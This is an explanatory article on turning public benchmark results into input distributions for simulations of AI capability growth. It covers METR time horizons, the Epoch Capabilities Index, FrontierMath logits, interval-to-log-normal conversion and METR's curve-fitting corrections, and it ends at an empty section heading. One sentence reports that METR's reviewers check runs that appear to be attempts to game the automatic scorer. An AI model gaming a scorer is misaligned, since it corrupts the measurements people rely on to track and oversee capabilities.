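# Using public benchmark trends to set scenario distributions for simulations of AI capability growth

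## What a capability simulation needs from benchmarks

A simulation of AI capability growth starts with an estimate of what AI systems can do now and applies an assumed pace of improvement to project their capabilities at later dates. Since 2025, many modellers have taken these numbers from public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to test successive AI systems. Their main source is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own.

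METR reports its results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a given probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Its estimates rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The estimates lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and much of the modelling since consists of deciding how far, and in what form, to extend that line.

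### Who builds these simulations, and why

The best-known builder of capability simulations is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. Its model forecasts when AI systems will take over AI research, and METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* that one of its own researchers had published a simplified version. Other papers use the same data for different purposes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses METR's trend as one of several inputs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects the progress of coding agents to study their effect on the economics of software. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the simplest projection, fitting one line to ten of the models METR measured and extending it to the end of 2030.

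Many of these people want "timelines", meaning estimates of how long AI will take to reach some milestone. Safety planning is a second use. Kwa and colleagues point out that many AI developers have promised to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities. A developer who must have a safeguard ready at a certain level needs to estimate when AI will reach it. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that, because the range is wide, a plan is bad if it needs more time than the fast course allows, or if it assumes the fast course and has no fallback if events take longer. A third use is in policy debates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart with helping to set off the campaign to slow AI development, and name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates.

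### What METR's suite consists of

An agentic benchmark scores whether an AI system completes multi-step tasks with tools, such as fixing a fault in a program. Most benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that scores reach a ceiling and the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good system from a better one. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, of METR, said that models usually do badly on a new benchmark, then developers improve them until scores reach that ceiling. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, so one measure can cover models released years apart.

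Every benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a budget during the test (METR calls this a "scaffold"). For its January 2026 update, METR (2026) ran the same tasks in two testing frameworks. o3 scored 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other, and its task scores differed by more than chance would readily explain. METR thinks o3 was somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

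A benchmark's task suite is its fixed set of tasks. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the 2025 edition, one of the easiest tasks, picking the shell script from four file names, took a person three seconds. A long one, making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster, took eight hours.

To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions as the AI systems, and times them. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's public data, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the figure. For the 29% of tasks where it could not get a valid timing,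 it uses an expert's estimate. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, even though tasks of that length are the ones that separate the strongest models from one another.

METR then runs each AI system six times on each task, according to its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An automatic scorer marks the runs, and human reviewers check those that look like attempts to game the scorer. METR fits a curve of success probability against how long the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter.

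A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it can work unattended. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

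All these tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, whereas most paid work draws on context that an outsider lacks. For this reason, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart describes little beyond benchmark performance. The suite has also run short of hard tasks, and METR calls any value above 16 hours on it unreliable. In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the main changes are much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, with weaker results where the work calls for judgment. Most published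 simulations still rely on the 228-task suite.

### The basic growth equation

Let h be the time horizon and T the number of years from a chosen starting date. The simplest simulation is then

ln h(T) = ln h0 + g × T

where ln is the natural logarithm, h0 is the starting level (the horizon at T = 0) and g is the growth rate, the yearly rise in ln h. Each year multiplies the horizon by e^g, whatever its level.

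For example, h0 could be 320 minutes, METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. This figure is only illustrative, because METR has since corrected a mistake that affected its published values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has a central value of 1.93 for g, which means the horizon doubles every 131 days. With these values, the horizon after one year is 320 × e^1.93 minutes, or about 37 hours.

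A modeller who wants a date solves the equation for T:

T = (ln h* − ln h0) / g

with h* as the target. For a working month of 167 hours this gives 1.8 years, which falls in the second half of 2027. Kwa and colleagues, who had a slower trend and weaker models to work from, put the same milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The trend line is normally fitted to frontier models, meaning those at or near the top of the chosen measure when they are released. The choice of models affects the slope. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits frontier models but excludes any with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* instead uses all models in METR's data with "gpt" in their names (10 of 32), which can include models that were well behind the best at the time.

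### Score ranges and trend reports

To use the equation, a modeller has to set a starting level and a growth rate, and decide whether to keep the curve shape, since a straight line in logarithms is an assumption. None of the three is known well enough to justify a single choice, and the public evidence on them comes in two forms.

A score range is one model's result with its uncertainty. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. One of the original paper's main authors writes in a note published by METR that the error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR gets its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, and treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a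 reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, added the missing uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals by 14%. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

A trend report gives a speed of improvement over several models. METR published a recent one in November 2026, from its 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate is far from ready to use as g, because it is a ratio of two speeds and a modeller must also know the earlier speed. It is also based on a capability index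 (one number per model, estimated statistically from its scores on many benchmarks), not on hours of human work. It covers one company, and heavy redactions in the published version limit what outsiders can check.

Trends in the time horizon are closer to what the equation needs, and they are more robust than individual values. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that raises or lowers every model's time horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. However, the slope depends on which years are included in the fit, and METR's own doubling times for different periods differ by more than a factor of two.

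In the worked case, uncertainty about the starting level shifts the forecast date by the same amount for every target, while uncertainty about the growth rate g shifts it more for more distant targets. With g held at 1.93, moving the starting level from 170 to 729 minutes brings the working month forward from 2.1 years to 1.4, a difference of about nine months. With the starting level held at 320 minutes, moving g across the range in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 1.57 to 2.36, also changes the date of the working month by about nine months, but it changes the date of a 2,000-hour working year by fifteen.

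Of the inputs a simulation needs, the shape of the growth curve is the one that public data determine least. METR reports on its tracker that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a competing hypothesis, and the years that matter to a simulation lie beyond the data in any case. According to the METR note, changing the parameter in the AI Futures Project's model that controls how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A modeller can put a distribution on such a parameter or assign weights to several curve shapes.

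### Drawing from the distributions

The starting level and the growth rate are both positive and their errors multiply, so the usual choice for each is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A log-normal never goes below zero, and it treats half and double as equally far from the median. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 has roughly this form. Its upper end is 409 minutes above the central estimate and its lower end is only 150 below, but the two distances are closer as ratios, at 2.3 and 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also uses a log-normal for the growth rate.

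If ln h0 and g both followed normal distributions, so would ln h(T), and a modeller could calculate its distribution with a simple formula. No such formula exists when g is log-normal or the growth curve bends, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They run the model many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. One draw might pair a starting level of 250 minutes with a growth rate of 1.7, which gives 23 hours after a year. The next might pair 500 minutes with 2.1, which gives 68 hours. After thousands of draws, the modeller sorts the results and reads off percentiles such as the 5th, 50th and 95th.

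### Forecasts and scenarios

Whether percentiles are probabilities depends on what the modeller is prepared to claim. A forecast gives the probability that something will happen. For example, thezvi puts the chance of an AI system that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under, and later events will be evidence for or against that estimate. A scenario is conditional, and describes one possible course of growth or a group of simulated courses that share a stated assumption, such as that the post-2023 trend continues or that governments agree on a pause. It can be worth simulating even if its author thinks the condition unlikely.

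The same output can be read as a conditional extrapolation or as a forecast, so the two are easily confused. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples its models 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the dates at which agents reach time horizons of a working day, week, month and year. It describes those dates as "an extrapolation if the fitted trend continues, not a forecast of product replacement". Its bands cover variation across the selected models but not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, and they give no weight to the trend breaking. Reading them as a 90% chance assumes that the trend is certain to continue.

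## Choosing a scale for capability

The growth equation above adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the time horizon each year. Most public benchmarks instead report the percentage of tasks solved, so anyone forecasting from these scores has to decide which quantity to extend in a straight line. This choice changes the forecast even over a few months.

### Percentage scores and the logit

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Tier 4 is the hardest of the collection's four levels. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch released the tier in July 2025. The best score reached 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% in September 2026.

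Suppose a modeller in May 2026 knows only the first two scores. A straight line through them rises 4.3 percentage points a month and gives about 65% for September. The same line passes 100% around May 2027 and falls below zero a little over a month before Tier 4 came out, and both results are impossible. AI systems that all score zero can also differ in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

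The usual remedy is to convert the score p to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is zero at a score of 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Tier 4 scores rose from 5% to 48% in ten months, which raised the logit by 2.86, from −2.94 to −0.08. Four more months at that pace would bring the logit to 1.07, or a score of about 74%.

A straight line in logits is an S-shaped curve in percentages, rising slowly near 0%, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. Studies cited in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) give some reason to expect this shape. In those studies, benchmark scores follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers have increased training compute exponentially, so its logarithm has risen in a straight line over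 time, and the logit of the score should also rise in a roughly straight line.

Both forecasts for September were far too low. The actual score has a logit of 3.7, so the logit has risen more than three times as fast per month since May as it did before. Some of that may be real acceleration, but the three scores do not measure the same thing.

The September score comes from a corrected version of the problem set. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model that achieved it, reports 98%. Vellum, a software company whose blog copies OpenAI's table, gives the unrounded 97.6% and labels the set "v2". If a problem has a faulty reference answer, a correct solution is marked wrong, so correcting the set can raise scores even if no system has improved. To tell how much of the jump comes from the corrections, someone would have to run the earlier systems on the corrected problems.

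The kind of system changed too. According to AgentWiki, a wiki and so a weak source, the 48% came from several AI agents working together, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on its own. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%. With 38% as the May value, the straight line gives 51% for September and the logit line 62%. Replacing the multi-agent system with a single model therefore changes the forecast more than changing the scale does. The number of attempts also matters. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs but solved partly different problems, and counting a problem solved in either run raised the score to 17%. On the logit line, that difference equals about a month of progress.

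Logits also become unstable when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a set of 48 problems, going from 24 solved to 25 raises the logit by 0.08, while going from 46 to 47 raises it by 0.71. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no logit. A modeller who fits a line to logits should therefore give little weight to scores near either end, and a benchmark close to saturation will soon stop providing usable scores. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, reports that Astra has solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch considers the tier saturated.

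The obvious next step is a harder set, but scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open mathematical problems with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. A logit line through 97.6% on the easier set and 3% on this one would show a collapse, even though the problems had become harder and Astra had not become worse.

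### Pooling benchmarks in a capability index

A capability index combines many benchmarks, so newer, harder ones can take over as old ones saturate. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published its method and fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The method assumes that every benchmark has an S-curve that links capability to score:

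expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

The logit of a model's expected score on a benchmark is α_b × (C_m − D_b), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should therefore score 50%. On any single benchmark, the capability index is the logit of the score, rescaled and shifted.

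The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Between 140 and 150 on the index, a model's expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates similar models well but saturates sooner.

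A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the table of observed scores. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range give little information about how far a model is above or below a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that scores on multiple-choice benchmarks are first rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise in the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

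The unit and the zero point are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch settles the matter by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This has a practical consequence for simulations. GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a growth rate in per cent a year has no meaning on this scale. In the growth equation the index takes the place of ln h, not of h:

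C(T) = C0 + k × T

where C0 is the starting value and k is the rise in index points per year. The modeller should also record which edition of the index the numbers come from, because Epoch refits everything when new scores arrive and a model's value can shift without any new test of that model.

Benchmark scores make an index value easier to interpret. In a table from Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 has an index value of 125.7. It scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 has a value of 150 and scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath.

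The index can also be translated into time horizons. Ho and colleagues took the models with both a capability estimate and a METR horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them and checked it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In the units of their original paper, where GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, the result is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

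This gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's 137. Most single benchmarks did worse. The median figure was 62% among the 18 with enough shared models for a comparison. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that five points on its capabilities index roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. A modeller could use that ratio to convert between the two measures, but agreement between them is not independent confirmation, because METR's time horizons are now among the benchmarks used to calculate the index.

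Pooling benchmarks into one scale requires assuming that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability estimates implied on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a multimodal one. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A simulation of software automation based on the general score would miss the part of a model's coding strength that the score does not reflect.

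### METR's success curve

The time horizon rests on the same S-curve, but the difficulty of a task now comes from a stopwatch. For AI system j and a task that takes people t minutes, METR assumes

logit(p) = α_j − β_j × log2(t)

where p is the chance of success, α_j is higher for stronger systems, and β_j is the amount by which the logit falls each time the task doubles in length. METR fits α_j and β_j to the system's successes and failures. It gives tasks from large families of similar tasks less weight, so that a single family cannot dominate the result. Solving for t gives the horizon at any chosen success rate p:

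t_p = 2^((α_j − logit(p)) / β_j)

At a 50% success rate, the logit is zero, so the formula simplifies to 2^(α_j / β_j). The horizon at any other success rate p is the 50% horizon divided by 2^(logit(p) / β_j).

METR's published ratios imply a β close to 0.6. With a β of 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes has an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes. It has a 41% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so a system can be well short of an eight-hour horizon and still complete many eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon is about a minute and a half, but this estimate deserves little trust because it depends on the shape of the curve far from the task lengths at which the system succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. METR fitted the curve to locate the 50% point, so a modeller who needs near-perfect reliability cannot safely use it to estimate the 99% horizon.

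Under the formula, if β stays the same from one system to the next, each doubling of the time horizon raises the logit by β on every task. With a β of 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 1.8. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals, a logit that rises in a straight line and an index that gains the same number of points each year then all describe the same growth. The choice of scale matters less for the shape of the projection than for what the result can be compared with, because only the horizon is measured in hours of human work.

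### Equal multiples and equal gains

METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems.

They started from a version of METR's curve in which all systems share one β. A METR researcher had already tried this version, and it predicted unseen results better than METR's original on 11 of their 12 measures. They then built two alternatives. Model 1 replaces log2(t) with a flexible curve f that can bend but never fall:

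logit(p) = α_j − β × f(log2 t)

Model 2 adds a separate difficulty for each task, scattered around f, so that two 20-minute tasks can differ. Repeated runs of one system on one task tend to end the same way, which the model also allows for. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs are all successes or all failures, whereas about 60% would be if runs were independent.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models using cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and scored its predictions on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. Both alternatives beat the shared-β version on all 12 measures. But much of the advantage came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest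 systems.

The main finding is that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. An AI system that can handle the two-minute tasks in METR's suite has little extra trouble with the half-hour ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

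If the underlying ability α rises steadily, the horizon grows quickly where f is flat and slowly where it is steep, so a doubling time reflects the shape of f as well as the pace of AI progress. The effect on past data seems limited. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities α from Model 2 and plotted them on METR's chart. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's trend line thus appears to track ability well, even where its values in minutes are off.

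Projections face a harder problem, because the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours and most simulations run well past that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the pattern. If f rose half as steeply beyond 30 hours, each gain in ability would bring twice as many doublings, and a doubling time of 131 days would fall to about 66 with no change in the pace of AI progress. If f rose twice as steeply, the doubling time would grow to 262 days. A modeller who projects to a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, has to make some assumption about f beyond 30 hours. One way is to widen the distribution of g for horizons beyond the data.

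They also assume, among other things, that the tasks are representative of real ones and that human time is comparable across tasks. Outside software, even the link between time and difficulty can fail. They cite work by METR on video-understanding tasks in which human time poorly predicted whether AI would succeed.

### Whether capability has a unit

Some critics go further and argue that no chart can show how much AI has improved. They say this would require an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. These critics hold that AI capability can only be ranked, so one model can be better than another, but "twice the improvement" or "faster progress" has no definite meaning.

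A benchmark score stands in for a skill, such as answering mathematics questions, and that skill stands in for capability, which is what people care about. If both links are loose, a higher score still suggests a better model, but the difference between two scores does not measure how much better. A student who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but that does not make her 50% better.

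An index also has this problem, according to the critics, because the assumed S-curve determines the spacing between models. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The tests also change along with the models, because benchmark makers want tests that separate current systems. Many newer tests focus on the reasoning tasks at which recent models excel. An upturn in the index could therefore come from tests that separate models better.

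The time horizon has a true zero and a natural unit, but minutes are an odd measure of capability. METR's later values are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. Taken literally, that single update would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this and turns the exponential curve into a straight line. The critics suspect that the curve reflects human working time, which may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for people. In that case a linear gain in AI ability would look like an exponential gain in hours.

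This is a good argument against reading quantities of capability off a chart. Whether it also undermines a simulation depends on what the simulation produces. Most produce dates, such as the day when the time horizon passes 167 hours. The logarithm of the horizon passes ln(167) on the same day, and any other rescaling that preserves order passes its equivalent value then too. The date is therefore the same on every such scale, and so are the percentiles of the dates across simulated runs. Averages of capability do depend on the scale. Two runs that reach 23 and 68 hours after a year average 45.5 hours, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 39.5. This is a reason to report medians and percentiles.

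The scale does matter when the modeller extends a trend, because "the trend will continue in a straight line" is a different claim on each scale. This is why the Tier 4 forecasts differ, at 65% and 74%. To choose between the scales, the modeller needs a record of which one has given straighter trends and better predictions on held-out data, but does not need a true unit of capability. The critics' point about changing tests matters for that record, since a change in the tests can bend an otherwise straight trend.

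Simulations where better AI speeds up AI research need a rule that turns capability into research speed. One modeller might assume that each doubling of the time horizon speeds up research by 10%, and another that every five index points do. If five points correspond to one doubling, the two simulations are the same, and neither needs an interval scale, but both need evidence for the 10%. A simulation requires a scale with a measured link to the outcome of interest, whether hours of work, money or the chance of completing a particular task. Such a link is harder to find than a tidy scale, and the critics' objection is strongest when a modeller leaves out the link.

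### One trend with two conclusions

Fogelson and colleagues, at MIT's FutureTech group, show how much can depend on the outcome. They ask whether cheap AI models will catch up with the most expensive ones. Frontier developers benefit from better hardware, better algorithms and growing budgets. A developer on a fixed budget benefits only from the first two and, by the study's estimates, follows the same path at about 55% of the speed.

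They apply this to METR's older trend, in which the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, and start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The success curve described above also converts each horizon into a success rate on tasks of a given length. Calculating from their formula and constants gives the following gaps between the two developers.

| Date | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Gap in horizon | Gap in success rate on one-hour tasks |
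|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 2.8 hours | 32 points |
| March 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 35 hours | 26 points |
| March 2033 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | 14,200 hours | 2.6 points |

The fixed-budget developer falls further behind when capability is measured in hours, but has almost caught up by 2033 when it is measured by success rates on one-hour tasks. Fogelson and colleagues call the curves stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the 2033 horizons lie far outside anything METR has measured. The contrast does not depend on the exact constants, however. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, as long as both developers keep improving exponentially. The gap closes on a measure without a limit only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute.

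The right column depends on how the model will be used. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often, so the success rate is the relevant scale for her, and the cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks, and for him the frontier model stays ahead. The same distinction applies to misuse. If the danger is that a model reliably helps a novice through one particular step, the relevant measure is the success rate on that step. A simulation that measures capability in hours would wrongly suggest that only the richest developers will ever pose the risk.

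Some outcomes fit neither scale. If a contract goes to whichever model scores best, a lead of 2.6 points can be worth as much as a lead of 32 points. A simulation of that market would have to model the ranking of competing systems, which a single frontier curve does not show.

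## From a reported score range to a starting level

The starting level h0 can be taken from the time horizon and interval that METR publishes for each model it measures, but the interval mainly covers error from the sampling of tasks. Changing the version of the task suite, the statistical curve, the scoring rule or the harness can also move the result, sometimes by more than the interval's whole width.

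### Turning an interval into a log-normal

METR bootstraps by resampling task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and refits the success curve each time. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the refitted horizons, so its width reflects how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

In a log-normal distribution these two percentiles lie 1.96 standard deviations below and above the centre on the logarithmic scale, a distance of 3.92 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

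σ = ln(upper / lower) / 3.92

For Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, ln(729 / 170) is 1.456 and σ is 0.37. Each run of the simulation then draws a number z from a standard bell curve and sets

h0 = m × e^(σz)

where m is the median.

METR's central estimate is 320 minutes, but the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale is 352. With m = 320, the simulated 95% range is 155 to 663 minutes, a little lower than the published one. To match all three published numbers, a modeller can use σ = 0.32 for draws below the median and σ = 0.42 for draws above it. For Opus 4.5 the choice makes little difference, since a 10% change in the starting level moves every forecast date by 18 days at the growth rate of 1.93 used above.

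The interval for Opus 4.5 used to be much wider. On the older suite of 170 tasks, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 289 minutes, with a range from 110 to 1,268, which gives a σ of 0.62. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and these additional long tasks account for most of the gain in precision.

The same update also changed the estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214 and o3's from 94 to 121, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. GPT-5's new estimate is within its old interval of 68 to 281 minutes. But because estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, a modeller who takes the starting level from one version of the suite and the growth rate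 from the other will combine two different trends.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program penalised steep success curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. A strong model solves most of the short tasks, so its curve starts high, and if the curve falls too slowly it reaches 50% at too long a task. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 320 minutes to 293. The interval above predates this correction, but a modeller can approximate the corrected interval by keeping the σ of 0.37 and centring the distribution on 293 minutes, which gives a 95% range of 142 to 607 minutes.

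Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, described the mistake in a note METR published later that month, then looked for other choices that could matter as much. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on the chart at the time, because its horizon is near the upper end of the suite's task lengths, where few tasks constrain the curve.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers per model, the horizon and the slope, so a model's failures on very short tasks affect its estimated success on very long ones. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

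Barry refitted the data with eleven other methods. One gives every model the same slope, another caps the success rate at 99.5% so that a rare failure on an easy task has little effect, and several let the data determine the shape of the curve. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. The method with a common slope gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fit.

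Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, prefers isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. This method gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 3.7 hours, about a quarter below METR's corrected figure, and Gulyas reports that its error on held-out data is 8% smaller than that of METR's curve. Isotonic regression is not among the methods that did best in Barry's test. Barry held out whole task families because tasks within a family can be very similar, so a flexible curve fitted to one of them can predict the others easily. His test is therefore more convincing than Gulyas's for predicting success on new kinds of task.

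About 15% of the task suite is public, so a model could have trained on those tasks. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research-engineering tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate when horizons are long.

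The other check concerns the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The largest values in noisy data tend to be too high, so the tasks labelled longest are probably shorter than their labels, which inflates the strongest models' horizons. To measure the effect, he added more noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He estimates that correcting for the noise lowers the strongest models' horizons by around 30%, but cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowers recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

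The table gives Barry's results for Opus 4.6. A few of the values follow from the percentage changes he reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for all models | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
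| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise, same slope | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 3 min |

These corrections overlap. Multiplying the largest reductions (35% for the curve, 40% for the private tasks and 36% for the noise) would give about three hours, but applying all three at once leaves more than five hours. After the noise adjustment, most of the curves agree closely. Starting a simulation from 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours delays every milestone by five months.

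### Combining the errors

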